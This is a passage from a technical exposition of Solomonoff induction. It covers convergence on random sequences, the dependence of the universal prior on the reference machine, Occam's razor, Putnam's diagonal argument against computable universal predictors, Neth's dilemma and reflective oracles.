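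Merging would make $r$ computable. After some finite string of results, $M$ and the true source would agree to within 1/4 on the probability of every future event. A computer could then search for a short interval that, under $M$, has a probability above 1/2 of containing the frequency of heads in a long run of future tosses. By the law of large numbers, such an interval exists and lies close to $r$. Longer runs would allow shorter intervals, so the computer could find $r$ to any precision, contrary to the assumption.

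The forecasts are still good in a weaker sense. $M$ includes every coin with a rational bias, and there are rational numbers as close to $r$ as one likes. Leike concludes that the fraction of steps in which $M$'s forecasts are not close to the true ones tends to zero.

The regret bound shows that the incomputability of the bias $r$ matters little. If $r$ lies between 1/4 and 3/4, rounding it to ten binary digits changes it by less than 0.0005, which adds less than one bit to the expected log loss over a million tosses. Specifying the ten digits takes another ten bits, in addition to the instructions for simulating a coin. Over the million tosses, $M$'s expected log loss therefore exceeds the true source's by at most about 11 bits plus the length of those instructions.

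Leike cites a proof by Daniil Ryabko that no single measure merges with coins of every bias, so choosing another prior would still leave some bias for which merging fails.

### Random sequences on which convergence fails

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, as long as their total probability is zero. These exceptions might all be sequences that look wrong for the source, such as an endless run of heads from a fair coin. Per Martin-Löf's 1966 definition of randomness makes "looks wrong" precise. A *test* is a computable list of procedures, the $n$th of which recognises a set of sequences with probability at most $2^{-n}$. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to all of these sets, and is *Martin-Löf random* if it fails no test.

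Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, gives the example of a sequence with a 0 in every third place. A fair coin produces a 0 in all of the first $n$ of these places with probability $2^{-n}$, so the sequence fails.

Leonid Levin found an equivalent definition in terms of $M$. A sequence $\omega$ is Martin-Löf random for a computable measure $\mu$ exactly when there is a constant $c$ such that

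$$M(\omega_{1:n})\le c\,\mu(\omega_{1:n})\quad\text{for all }n,$$

where $\omega_{1:n}$ is the first $n$ bits. In other words, $M$'s total log loss is never lower than that of the true source by more than a fixed number of bits. Since the sequences with this property have probability 1 under $\mu$, it would be natural for $M$'s forecasts to converge on all of them.

A standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi stated that $M$'s predictions converge to those of $\mu$ on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for $\mu$. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, pointed out a gap in the proof and offered 128 euros for a solution. The proof assumed that the ratio $M(\omega_{1:n})/\mu(\omega_{1:n})$ has a limit if it stays below a constant, but a bounded ratio can oscillate forever. Vladimir Vovk proved in 1987 that the forecasts of two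 computable measures converge to each other on every sequence that is random for both, but his result does not settle the question because $M$ is not computable.

Hutter's 2005 paper used two coins to show that a proof of the textbook claim would need more than dominance, which $M$ shares with all mixtures. The coins land heads with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 and have equal weights. Suppose the tosses alternate, starting with tails. After every even number of tosses, both coins have given the data the same probability. The mixture's probability for the data therefore stays within a constant factor of each coin's, as in Levin's condition with the mixture in place of $M$. But its forecast for heads alternates between 1/2 and 3/8, so it converges to neither 1/4 nor 3/4. The example doesn't refute the textbook claim, because this sequence is not Martin-Löf random for either coin.

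The claim turned out to be false. Hutter and Muchnik's *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2018, first appeared in 2004) showed that some universal priors fail to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequences. Saarinen reports that Lattimore and Hutter later proved that every universal prior fails on some such sequence when the source is a fair coin. His thesis extends Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, from the fair coin to any computable measure that meets a boundedness condition.

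Saarinen considers these failures further evidence against the idea that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard for learning, although he allows that their importance depends on how often such sequences occur in useful problems. If a computable measure generates the data, such sequences occur with probability zero. The results are therefore a weak reason to distrust $M$'s forecasts, but they refute the claim that $M$ succeeds on every sequence that passes all tests of randomness.

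Randomness and convergence are more closely linked when the prior is computable. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) characterises weak merging between computable measures in terms of both Martin-Löf randomness and a less demanding definition by Claus-Peter Schnorr. Hutter and Muchnik found that some priors that can be approximated from below also converge on all Martin-Löf random sequences. They constructed one such prior, which is not universal, as a mixture over a smaller class of semimeasures they call nearly-measures.

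## How far the ranking depends on the reference machine

Program length depends on the reference machine, so changing the machine can change which of two hypotheses has the higher prior. The *invariance theorem* limits this effect. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) traces the theorem to a hint in Solomonoff's 1964 paper and to independent statements by Kolmogorov and Chaitin.

Let $U$ and $V$ be universal machines. Since $U$ can imitate $V$, there is a fixed string $s$, the simulator, such that $U$ prints on $s$ followed by any program $p$ exactly what $V$ prints on $p$. Another simulator $t$ lets $V$ imitate $U$. For every string $x$, therefore,

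$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+\ell(s)\quad\text{and}\quad K_V(x)\le K_U(x)+\ell(t).$$

The lengths $\ell(s)$ and $\ell(t)$ depend on the two machines but not on $x$. If $s$ has 500 bits and $t$ has 800, a string with complexity 10,000 on $V$ has complexity between 9,200 and 10,500 on $U$. The total log losses of the two machines' universal priors differ by at most 800 bits on any data.

When two hypotheses are compared, the lengths of both simulators matter, so changing machines can shift the difference between the hypotheses' lengths by up to 1,300 bits. A hypothesis whose program is more than 1,300 bits shorter than its rival's on one machine is therefore also shorter on the other. For smaller differences, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the order stays the same. In the earlier example of the pea crosses, theory X was 30 bits shorter than theory Y. That order is guaranteed to stay the same on another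 machine only if the two simulators together take fewer than 30 bits.

The constant has no upper limit across machines. For example, if $c$ is a string of a million patternless bits, a machine $W$ can print $c$ when its first input bit is 1 and run the rest of the input on $U$ when the first bit is 0. The complexity of $c$ on $W$ is 1. Every program for $U$ works on $W$ with one extra bit, so the odds among those programs stay the same. But a simulator of $W$ on $U$ has to contain $c$, which takes about a million bits.

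The usefulness of the invariance theorem depends on whether we choose the machines or the string first, as Sterkenburg explains. If we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, the difference in complexity per bit tends to zero. On every machine, the complexity of $n$ 1s grows at most like $\log n$, and that of a typical random string grows like $n$. If we instead fix a string and then choose the machines, its two complexities can differ by any amount. Some writers conclude that the complexity of a single finite string is meaningless.

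The theorem also covers only the total lengths of programs. A shortest program often describes a regularity and then the remaining noise, and one might want to measure the regularity alone. Sterkenburg cites a 2015 argument by Bloem and colleagues that no useful way of separating the two gives the same answer, up to a constant, on all machines.

### Reversed odds

Suppose hypothesis $P$ takes 10 bits on $U$ and 30 on $V$, while $Q$ takes 30 bits on $U$ and 10 on $V$. The prior odds are $2^{20}$ to 1, about a million to one, in favor of $P$ on $U$ and in favor of $Q$ on $V$. Data then shift the log odds by the same amount on both machines, because the likelihood ratio depends only on the two hypotheses' forecasts.

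In the earlier coin example, $P$ gives heads a probability of 0.75 and $Q$ gives it 0.5. If $P$ is true, it gains an average of 0.189 bits on $Q$ per toss.

| Tosses | Average evidence for $P$ | Odds on $U$ | Odds on $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | $2^{20}$ to 1 for $P$ | $2^{20}$ to 1 for $Q$ |
| 106 | 20 bits | $2^{40}$ to 1 for $P$ | 1 to 1 |
| 400 | 75 bits | $2^{95}$ to 1 for $P$ | $2^{55}$ to 1 for $P$ |

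The odds on the two machines differ by a factor of $2^{40}$, however much data arrives. Even so, with enough data the probability of $P$ comes close to 1 on both machines. The mixture's regret relative to $P$ is at most 30 bits on $V$ and 10 bits on $U$.

Suppose that $P$ and $Q$ make the same forecasts for a thousand steps and then predict opposite bits with certainty. The first thousand observations do not change the odds between them. If we ignore all other hypotheses, someone using $U$ is then 99.9999% sure of the bit that $P$ predicts, and someone using $V$ is equally sure of the opposite bit. The next observation will rule out $P$ or $Q$, but until then the forecast for that bit depends entirely on the machine.

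If $P$ and $Q$ always make the same forecasts, as two programs do when one simulates an extra, undetectable particle, no evidence can change the odds between them, so the odds stay reversed between the two machines. This doesn't affect any forecast, but anyone who reads the odds as a degree of belief about what exists will remain nearly certain of $P$ on one machine and of $Q$ on the other.

### Waiting for the data

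A common reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. If a computable measure generates the data, every universal prior's forecasts converge to the true ones with probability 1, and so to each other's. A poor choice of machine only weakens the guarantee. If the source's program is 1,000 bits longer on one machine than on another, the bound on the total expected squared error rises by about 347.

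The difference can disappear quickly if the data supply what a machine lacks. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on the errors still to come after data $x$ of length $n$:

$$\text{expected future error}\;\le\;\big(K(\mu\mid x)+K(n)\big)\ln 2+O(1).$$

Here $K(\mu\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the source $\mu$ when given $x$. One example is a source that endlessly repeats a single image whose complexity is about a million bits. If that image is the string $c$ built into $W$, then $W$ has a huge advantage over $U$ during the first showing. From the second showing on, a short program on either machine can copy the image from the earlier data.

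The reply does not hold for every sequence. Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine there is another universal machine and a sequence on which the two priors' forecasts never converge to each other. The proof uses Hutter and Muchnik's construction of a random sequence on which some universal prior fails to converge. The theorem establishes only that each machine has at least one such rival, so it is weaker than his later remark that such sequences exist for any two universal priors.

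He contrasts this with a family of rules studied by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to base inductive probability on logic. After $s$ 1s in $n$ observations, these rules forecast another 1 with probability

$$\frac{s+\lambda\gamma}{n+\lambda},$$

where $\gamma$ is the initial forecast and $\lambda$ controls how slowly the data override it. Laplace's rule has $\gamma=1/2$ and $\lambda=2$. After a thousand 1s it gives 0.999, while the rule with $\lambda=20$ gives 0.990. The difference between any two such rules tends to zero on every sequence, because the observed frequency eventually outweighs the fixed terms.

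The invariance theorem does not guarantee the same for universal priors. It keeps the ratio of two priors' probabilities between fixed limits, but the ratio can stay within those limits without converging. Sterkenburg corrects a sentence of his own from 2016 that claimed the theorem did provide this guarantee.

These sequences have probability zero if the source is computable, so they matter mainly to someone who relies on the regret bound instead of assuming a computable source. The bound guarantees that two universal priors will have nearly the same total log loss, but not that they will ever agree on the next bit.

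Neth argues that anyone who replaces the universal prior with a computable approximation cannot appeal to convergence, because approximations lack that guarantee. The appeal to convergence also assumes that the observer's actions do not affect which data arrive. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites examples by Leike and Hutter in which a suitable choice of machine makes any given way of acting count as optimal. An agent that starts with such a prior may never make the observations that would correct it.

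### The search for a natural machine

Rathmanner and Hutter regard machines like $W$ as pathological because building one requires knowing $c$ beforehand, much as an engineer would have to wire a long arbitrary number into a computer's hardware. They compare the reference machine to assembly language, the low-level code into which a computer translates programs written in other languages. A new language could make `print j` a complete program for $c$, but the translated program would still have to contain all of $c$.

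Rathmanner and Hutter use Hutter's *short compiler assumption*, which says that any two natural machines have short simulators for each other. If all natural machines satisfy it, a string's complexity differs by only a small constant from one natural machine to another. One could test whether a particular machine is natural by checking whether an agreed reference machine has a short simulator for it. They admit that there is no agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

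Short simulators cannot by themselves remove the circularity in defining a natural machine. Two machines that both have the same million-bit string $c$ built in can simulate each other with short programs, since each can use its own copy, so each is natural by the other's standard. The test sorts machines into groups whose members resemble each other, but another criterion is needed to determine which group is free of bias.

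The reversed odds above are possible even with very short simulators, such as two of 20 bits each. Goodman's "grue" has the same structure. A language with basic words for the color-switching properties can define "green" by mentioning the date of the switch, just as English can define "grue". Translation is short in both directions, yet each language makes the properties named by its own basic words look simpler. Assuming short simulators therefore preserves the ranking of hypotheses that differ greatly in length, but the ranking can still reverse when the difference is small.

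Sterkenburg describes Müller's 2010 attempt to do without a reference machine. Universal machines can emulate one another, and on random input a machine is more likely to start emulating those it can simulate with a short program. Müller treated this as a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk had a stable long-run distribution, the share of time it spent at each machine would give that machine a weight that didn't depend on an initial choice of machine. Müller found that no such distribution exists, and concluded that neither his approach nor any similar one can completely remove the dependence on the machine.

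### Choosing before the data arrive

One can at least require people to choose a machine before they see the data. This rules out machines like $W$, except by luck, but it does not determine which machine to choose. Two people can choose $U$ and $V$ in good faith, before any observation, and still begin with opposite odds of a million to one.

Sterkenburg quotes Solomonoff as recalling that he had long considered the dependence on the machine a serious flaw and had looked for an objective choice. He later treated the machine as the way a person's prior information enters the theory. This fits the earlier result that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing weights for a mixture. On this view, choosing a reference machine is the problem of choosing priors in another form. But the theory ensures that no permitted choice gives a computable hypothesis zero weight, and that the priors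 from any two choices differ by at most a constant factor.

### Averaging over machines

If no machine is privileged, one might average over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, from August 2026, does so by giving each universal machine $U_i$ a weight $h_i$ and defining

$$P_h(x)=\sum_i h_i\,M_{U_i}(x),$$

where $M_{U_i}$ is the universal prior of $U_i$. The weights $h_i$ form a *hyperprior*, a prior over priors.

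With equal weights on $U$ and $V$ and none on other machines, the odds between $P$ and $Q$ are even. With 99% of the weight on $U$, they are 99 to 1 in favor of $P$. Averaging therefore replaces each machine's extreme odds with odds that depend on the hyperprior, which someone still has to choose. The paper proves that the hierarchical priors are exactly the ordinary universal priors, so averaging over machines is equivalent to using some single machine. The paper also acknowledges that the hyperprior has taken over the machine's role.

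The scheme does add a way to learn which machines suit a collection of separate sequences. After each sequence, it multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine assigned to the sequence. Suppose $U$ and $V$ start with equal weights, $P$ and $Q$ are the only hypotheses, and $P$ predicts the first sequence with certainty while $Q$ rules it out. $U$ assigned that sequence a probability of $2^{-10}$ and $V$ assigned it $2^{-30}$, so the weights now favor $U$ by $2^{20}$ to 1. For the next sequence, the odds of $P$ against $Q$ start at about 524,000 to 1 instead of 1 to 1.

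The total log loss over the collection exceeds that of any machine $U_i$ by at most $-\log h_i$, so the average excess per sequence tends to zero as the collection grows. A bad initial hyperprior therefore matters less over time, provided the sequences come from a common source. The scheme does not help in this way with a single sequence, or when $P$ and $Q$ always make the same forecasts. If $U$ and $V$ differ only in how they divide the weight between $P$ and $Q$, each sequence has the same probability under both machines, so no data can shift weight from one machine to the other.

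*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* calls its theorem a partial answer to the search for natural machines. If some class of machines is better for induction, a hyperprior that merely gives every universal machine some weight will not single it out. The theorem narrows the search but does not identify a natural machine.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

The dispute over natural machines affects a larger claim, that Solomonoff's theory proves the value of preferring simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg finds hints of the argument for this claim in many places, including Li and Vitányi's textbook, and spells it out.

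1. Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity, because they give a higher probability to the next bit that makes the data more compressible.
2. These predictors are reliable, because their forecasts converge to the truth in essentially every case.
3. Therefore predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable.

He objects that the two premises express the same assumption. Solomonoff's predictors are also the mixtures over all lower semicomputable hypotheses, and "essentially every case" means every case in which a computable measure generates the data. The conclusion then becomes that predictors which assume a computable source succeed when the source is computable. Any mixture succeeds in the same way when the true source is one of its hypotheses.

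In his later chapter, Sterkenburg identifies dominance as the property that makes the forecasts converge. Suppose we swap the weights of a 10-bit hypothesis and a 1,000-bit one in a universal mixture. The new mixture still dominates every hypothesis, and its forecasts still converge for every computable source. So do the forecasts of the dominant semimeasures that Wood and colleagues found outside the class of universal priors.

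At most 1,024 hypotheses can each have a weight of $2^{-10}$ or more, so the weights in any infinite list must eventually become small. A defender could reply that no prior can therefore favor complexity throughout. But the weights must shrink under every ordering of the hypotheses, including one that starts with those we find most complicated, so this doesn't require the early hypotheses to be simple.

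Rathmanner and Hutter defend description length as the most general and intuitive measure of simplicity. A plain coffee mug is simpler than one with a word printed on it because it takes less to describe. They also stress that the universal prior learns simple sources faster, since its error bound grows with $K(\mu)$. But the bound follows from the weight of the true hypothesis, so after the exchange of weights above, the 1,000-bit hypothesis would have the smaller error bound.

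They also offer evidence that the world is full of simple structure. Programs that compress images by finding patterns repeated at different scales work especially well on natural scenery, and numbers with short descriptions appear more often on the internet. This evidence gives good reason to expect a preference for short descriptions to be useful in practice. It doesn't provide the justification Sterkenburg is asking about, which must not assume that the world is simple. Expecting structure in new data because past data had it is itself an induction.

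Sterkenburg allows that the argument could be rescued if it connected two ideas that seemed different, since a valid proof can be informative in this way even though its premises contain its conclusion. The argument would do this if compressibility were a natural measure of simplicity and not just another name for high prior probability. But a description of length $L$ corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$, so any probability assignment can be described as giving higher probability to what is short in its own code. The prior of machine $W$ gives high probability to the patternless string $c$, and on $W$ that string is as simple as a string can be.

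Requiring the reference machine to be natural would exclude $W$, but the argument would then need a new second premise. All universal priors have the same convergence guarantee, so preferring what is simple on natural machines would need to have some further advantage. Hutter's proposed advantage was that the weights $2^{-K(i)}$ are the largest lower semicomputable ones, up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg replies that every universal prior, including $W$'s, can be written as a mixture whose weights have this property.

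## Why the universal prior cannot be computed

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Carnap's attempt to base inductive probability on logic. He set two conditions for a universal method of prediction. Its forecasts should converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence, and a computer should be able to calculate them. Sterkenburg explains that a method that fails the first condition would miss patterns that people could detect, and one that fails the second hardly counts as a method. Putnam showed that no method meets both conditions.

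### Putnam's diagonal argument

1. Take any predictor whose forecasts a computer can calculate.
2. Calculate its forecast for the first bit, and write down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2.
3. Calculate its forecast for the next bit, given the bits written so far, and again write down a bit with a probability of at most 1/2. Repeat this forever.
4. The result is a computable sequence, because a computer can carry out every step.
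5. The predictor never gives the next bit of this sequence a probability above 1/2, so its forecasts do not converge to the correct bits.

Laplace's rule, which belongs to Carnap's family of rules, is an easy example. Suppose we write a 1 whenever the rule gives 1 a probability of at most 1/2, and a 0 otherwise. The rule starts at 1/2, so we write 1. It then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so we write 0. This brings the forecast back to 1/2, and we write 1 again. The resulting sequence is 101010…, which Laplace's rule never learns to predict.

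We could repair the rule by mixing it equally with program Y, which prints 1 and 0 alternately. The mixture learns 101010…, but it gives a first 1 a probability of 0.75, so its diagonal sequence starts with a 0. That 0 rules out Y, and the full diagonal sequence is 01101010…. We could add a program for this sequence to the mixture too, but the new mixture would have another diagonal sequence.

A computer that can only approximate the forecasts may never determine whether one of them is exactly 1/2. The argument still works, because approximating a forecast to within 0.05 is enough to find a bit with a probability of at most 0.55.

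The diagonal sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, since a program for it can consist of the predictor's program and a short instruction. If the predictor's program is 5,000 bits long and the instruction is 200 bits, then after a million observations the predictor's total log loss is at least a million bits, while $M$'s is at most 5,200 bits plus a constant. $M$'s forecasts converge on every computable sequence, so Putnam's argument implies that no computer can calculate them, however much time and memory it has.

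### How semimeasures avoid the argument

We can read Levin's theory of semimeasures as an attempt to get around this result. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, examines whether the attempt succeeds.

The idea is easier to see with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a computer could list exactly the programs that turn every whole number into a whole number. A new program $g$ could then take any number $n$, run the $n$th program on the list with input $n$, and add 1 to the result. Since $g$ always gives an answer, it must be on the list, say in seventh place. But then $g(7)$ equals $g(7)+1$, which is impossible, so no computer can produce such a list. If the list also includes programs that may run forever, the contradiction disappears, because the calculation of $g(7)$ never ends.

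Levin's framework does the same for probabilities. A computer cannot list exactly the computable measures, but it can list all monotone machines, including those that stop printing, so $M$ belongs to the class of semimeasures it dominates. Putnam's construction does not apply to $M$ because it requires finding a bit with a probability of at most 1/2, and rising lower bounds on $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ are not enough to identify that bit.

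### Why the escape fails for forecasts

A forecast is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$. As a computer finds more programs, its lower bounds on both numbers rise, so their ratio can go up or down.

Suppose the data are ten 1s. Besides programs A (10 bits, prints 1 forever) and C (5 bits, copies its input), we consider only E, an 8-bit program that takes an hour to print ten 1s and then runs for a long time without printing more. The search might go as follows.

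| Stage of the search | Bound on $M$ for ten 1s | Bound on $M$ for eleven 1s | Estimated forecast of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C found | 0.000031 | 0.000015 | 0.500 |
| A found as well | 0.001007 | 0.000992 | 0.985 |
| E has printed ten 1s | 0.004913 | 0.000992 | 0.202 |
| E prints an eleventh 1 | 0.004913 | 0.004898 | 0.997 |

If E prints a 0 instead, or nothing more, the estimate stays at 0.202.

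Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no computer can approximate $M$'s forecasts from below. Sterkenburg has a shorter proof by contradiction.

1. Calculate rising lower bounds on the forecast of a 1 after no data, after 1, after 11 and so on, all in parallel, until one of the bounds exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because 1111… is computable and $M$'s forecasts converge on it.
2. Write down the 1s that led to this forecast, followed by a 0.
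3. Do the same for the forecasts after this string, after this string and one more 1, and so on. Again a bound must exceed 1/2 eventually, because the string followed by endless 1s is computable.
4. Write down those 1s and another 0, and continue in this way forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, so $M$'s forecasts must converge on it, as they do on every computable sequence. But the sequence contains infinitely many 0s, and before each of them $M$ assigned a probability above 1/2 to a 1. The forecasts therefore do not converge, and this contradiction shows that the supposed approximation cannot exist.

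No algorithm can approximate $M$'s forecasts from above either. The forecasts of a 0 and a 1 add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2. If an algorithm could compute upper bounds that converge down to the forecasts, it would eventually find a bit whose forecast is below 0.6. Appending that bit at every step would produce a computable sequence on which $M$ always gives the next bit a probability below 0.6. This contradicts the fact that $M$'s forecasts of the correct next bit converge to 1 on every computable sequence.

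The forecast is still limit computable. Dividing the two lower bounds gives estimates that converge to it, but we can't tell how close any estimate is.

| Quantity | Converging lower bounds | Converging upper bounds | Converging estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under a computable measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $M(x)$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forecasts of $M$ | No | No | Yes |
| $M_{\text{norm}}(x)$ and its forecasts | No | No | Yes |

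### Odds that no calculation can confirm

In the example above, the estimate of 0.985 looks reliable until E prints its tenth 1. We can't make sure an estimate is reliable by waiting for every short program to finish printing, because some run forever without printing anything more, and no algorithm can recognise all such programs.

This also affects the odds between hypotheses. If two programs both give complete forecasts, a computer can calculate the odds between them from their lengths and likelihoods. But suppose the eleventh observation is a 1 and E is still running. If E eventually prints a 1, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of E over A. If it prints a 0 or never prints anything, the data have eliminated it. If E in fact never prints anything, we cannot find that out by running it for longer.

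The odds of a hypothesis against all its rivals together are even harder to compute, because they depend on $M(x)$. A's share of the total weight is its own weight divided by $M(x)$, so a lower bound on $M(x)$ gives an upper bound on the share. After ten 1s, the upper bound on A's share falls from 0.97 to 0.20 when the computation shows that E prints them too. However, there is no general procedure for confirming that a hypothesis has nearly all the weight.

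Anyone who needs a forecast has to stop the calculation at some point. Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's argument then applies again. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting forecasts are computable and fail on some computable sequence. If no computable rule does, no algorithm can carry out the method.

Accepting every limit-computable predictor as a legitimate method does not help either. An *oracle* for the halting problem is a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. With one, someone could calculate the forecasts of any limit-computable predictor and carry out Putnam's construction against it. The diagonal sequence would itself be limit computable, so no limit-computable predictor succeeds on all limit-computable sequences. Sterkenburg notes that the same two proofs, with more powerful oracles, rule out a universal predictor at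 every higher level of the standard hierarchy of incomputability.

Sterkenburg argues that it is as reasonable to call $M$ unsatisfactory on both of Putnam's conditions as to value it as the best compromise between them. Its forecasts are not computable, and its class of rivals includes semimeasures that nobody could use for prediction. He adds that if computability doesn't matter, a mixture over the computable measures alone is simpler and never loses probability. This is a fair objection to calling $M$ a method, but $M$ has the advantage that a computer can approximate its probabilities from below.

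### Neth's dilemma

There are standard replies to the objections that $M$ depends on the choice of reference machine and that it is incomputable. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that the two replies are incompatible.

1. Universal priors based on different machines can give opposite forecasts from the same data.
2. The standard reply is that their forecasts converge as data accumulate, provided that a computable measure generates the data.
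3. Nobody can calculate the forecasts of any universal prior.
4. The standard reply is that people can use a computable approximation, for instance by limiting the number of steps for which each program runs.
5. By Putnam's argument, any computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different sequences.
6. The convergence theorem assumes that the priors agree on which events have probability zero, so it does not cover all pairs of approximations.

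Anyone who approximates the universal prior therefore loses the guarantee that the choice of machine will stop mattering, because that guarantee requires the exact prior, which nobody can use.

In an extreme case, one approximation is an equal mixture of the fair coin and A, and the other is an equal mixture of the fair coin and Y. If every observation is a 1, the first approximation gives another 1 a probability of 0.9995 after ten observations, and this probability approaches 1 as the run continues. The second observation rules out Y, so the second approximation gives another 1 a probability of 1/2 from then on. The probability that all later bits are 1s tends to 1 under the first approximation and is zero under the second, so the two diverge as data accumulate. In general, if one measure gives positive probability to an event that another excludes, the first also gives positive probability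 to this kind of polarisation.

A predictor that extends its search on a computable schedule as the data arrive is still a single computable predictor, so it has a diagonal sequence of its own. Extending the search would still help with any particular pattern, and the second approximation would eventually find A.

Another option is to accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. These would converge, but only because they all exclude the same computable sequences. Choosing which sequences to exclude would then require a substantive assumption about the world, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

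Neth doubts that a person could have $M$ as their real prior and use the approximation only as a tool for calculating with it, since any physical reasoner can presumably represent and act on only a computable prior. Even if he is wrong, two people might hold universal priors that converge while the approximate forecasts they act on differ forever.

A more modest reply is that two approximations can agree without being universal. If both are mixtures that include the true source, both converge to it and therefore to each other. This is enough for many purposes, but it assumes that the source is among the hypotheses they share. Neth's argument does not rule out this kind of agreement. He thinks it suits Bayesians who already regard the prior as expressing personal assumptions.

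### Worlds with incomputable processes

The ideal prior $M$ may itself exclude too much. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai imagines aliens who claim that their device decides the truth of every statement in some formal language. Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently rich formal language can define truth for its own statements. A prior based on descriptions in that language would therefore give the aliens' claim probability zero, while Dai would give it a small positive probability.

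For $M$, the corresponding device is one that solves the halting problem. Suppose it goes through a list of all programs in order and prints 1 for each program that halts and 0 for each that doesn't. The resulting infinite sequence is not computable, and $M$ gives positive probability to an individual infinite sequence only if it is computable. $M$ therefore gives probability zero to the statement that the device is always right.

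$M$ still predicts the device's answers well. To reproduce the first million answers, a program needs only the number of answers and the number of 1s among them. It runs all million listed programs in parallel until the number that have halted equals the number of 1s, and the rest never halt. The number of 1s takes about 20 bits, so $M$'s total log loss over a million answers is at most a few dozen bits plus a constant. As with Laplace's rule and the black ravens, $M$ nearly always gives the next correct answer a high probability, but the probability it gives to all answers being correct stays at zero.

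$M$ can also use the answers to predict other things. One commenter on Dai's post supposes that people run the programs after the device classifies them. A computable rule can read the device's answers from the data and predict that a program marked 0 will not halt. This rule is one of the hypotheses in $M$, and its weight grows as its predictions succeed.

The regret bound is a more general reply because it holds for any data. If human forecasters are computable, their advantage over $M$ cannot grow without limit, even if the data come from an incomputable process.

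The bound may be enormous, since it depends on the length of a program that forecasts as the person does. It also assumes that the person sees only the data. Someone who can privately query a device that solves the halting problem could use it to calculate $M$'s forecasts and, from those, every bit of the sequence in Legg's construction. $M$ loses at least one bit per observation on that sequence.

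Dai also asks whether Solomonoff induction might be good enough in practice even if it led to beliefs we would consider incorrect. The regret bound is a good reason to think so where only prediction from shared data matters. It does not resolve the objection that $M$ gives a halting device zero probability before any evidence. A similar prior over programs that can use a halting oracle would give such a device positive probability, but would give zero probability to a device that decides which of those programs halt.

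Dai's other argument, based on Berry's paradox, applies to every prior. For any distribution $P$, let $x$ be the first string, in some fixed order, whose probability under $P$ is below a certain tiny number. That sentence is a short description of $x$, so a prior that favors short descriptions should apparently give $x$ a higher probability than $P$ does. Commenters object that the sentence is not a program for $x$, and that if $P$ is incomputable, nobody can use the sentence to find $x$. Dai answers that we cannot rule out a physical process that could find $x$ and show it to us. The commenters are right that Solomonoff's theory counts only programs as descriptions, but Dai's answer is about whether it should, which no theorem about $M$ can settle.

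### Reflective oracles

A computer with a halting oracle can calculate $M$'s forecasts. But programs that use the oracle form a wider class of hypotheses, and none of them can calculate the forecasts of the best mixture over that class. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains how reflective oracles allow the best mixture to belong to the same class as the hypotheses it combines.

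A *reflective oracle* answers questions about probabilistic programs that can themselves use the same oracle. Given the data so far, such a program tosses coins and may output a next bit. Each question is whether a particular program, given a particular data string, outputs a 1 with a probability above a chosen threshold. If the program always outputs a bit, the oracle answers yes when the probability is above the threshold and no when it is below. When the two are equal, it may answer at random.

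The random answers prevent the contradiction in Putnam's argument. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting a 1 is above 1/2, then outputs a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Always giving the same answer would make the oracle wrong, whichever answer it gave. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs a 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability equals the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time.

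The oracle also divides any probability that a program outputs nothing between the outputs 0 and 1. For example, if a program outputs a 1 with probability 0.5, a 0 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.3, the oracle uses some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.8 as the probability of a 1. The probabilities of the two outputs then add up to 1, so every program defines a measure.

Kusum builds on earlier work showing that this class of measures contains its own best predictor. That predictor dominates every measure in the class, and a program with access to the oracle can calculate its forecasts to any desired accuracy. It therefore satisfies Putnam's two conditions, with "computable" replaced by "computable with the oracle".

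This approach requires a reflective oracle, and no reflective oracle is computable. Kusum cites proofs that such oracles exist and that some are limit computable. But if one were computable, the best predictor would be too, which Putnam's theorem rules out because the predictor's class includes all computable measures. The definition of a reflective oracle also does not determine how the oracle should complete the forecasts of silent programs, so someone has to choose an oracle as well as a reference machine.

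Reflective oracles help when several reasoners try to predict each other. No computer can calculate $M$'s forecasts, so if two players both act on them, their behavior need not match any hypothesis in $M$. Leike used a reflective oracle to construct a limit-computable class in which the players' strategies are among the hypotheses they consider.

For a single predictor, the main benefit is that hypotheses can refer to its own forecasts. Kusum uses this to prove that the best predictor is *calibrated* on every sequence. Roughly, if it keeps forecasting a 1 with a probability of about 0.7, then about 70% of those bits are 1s in the long run. Suppose only 60% were. A rival predictor that copied the forecasts but replaced 0.7 with 0.6 would gain about 0.033 bits each time. A program with the oracle can calculate the rival's forecasts, so the rival belongs to the class, and dominance limits its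 total gain. If the limit were 50 bits, the discrepancy could last for only about 1,500 such forecasts. Kusum applies the same method to rules that predict only some of the bits.

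## Hypotheses that predict only part of the data

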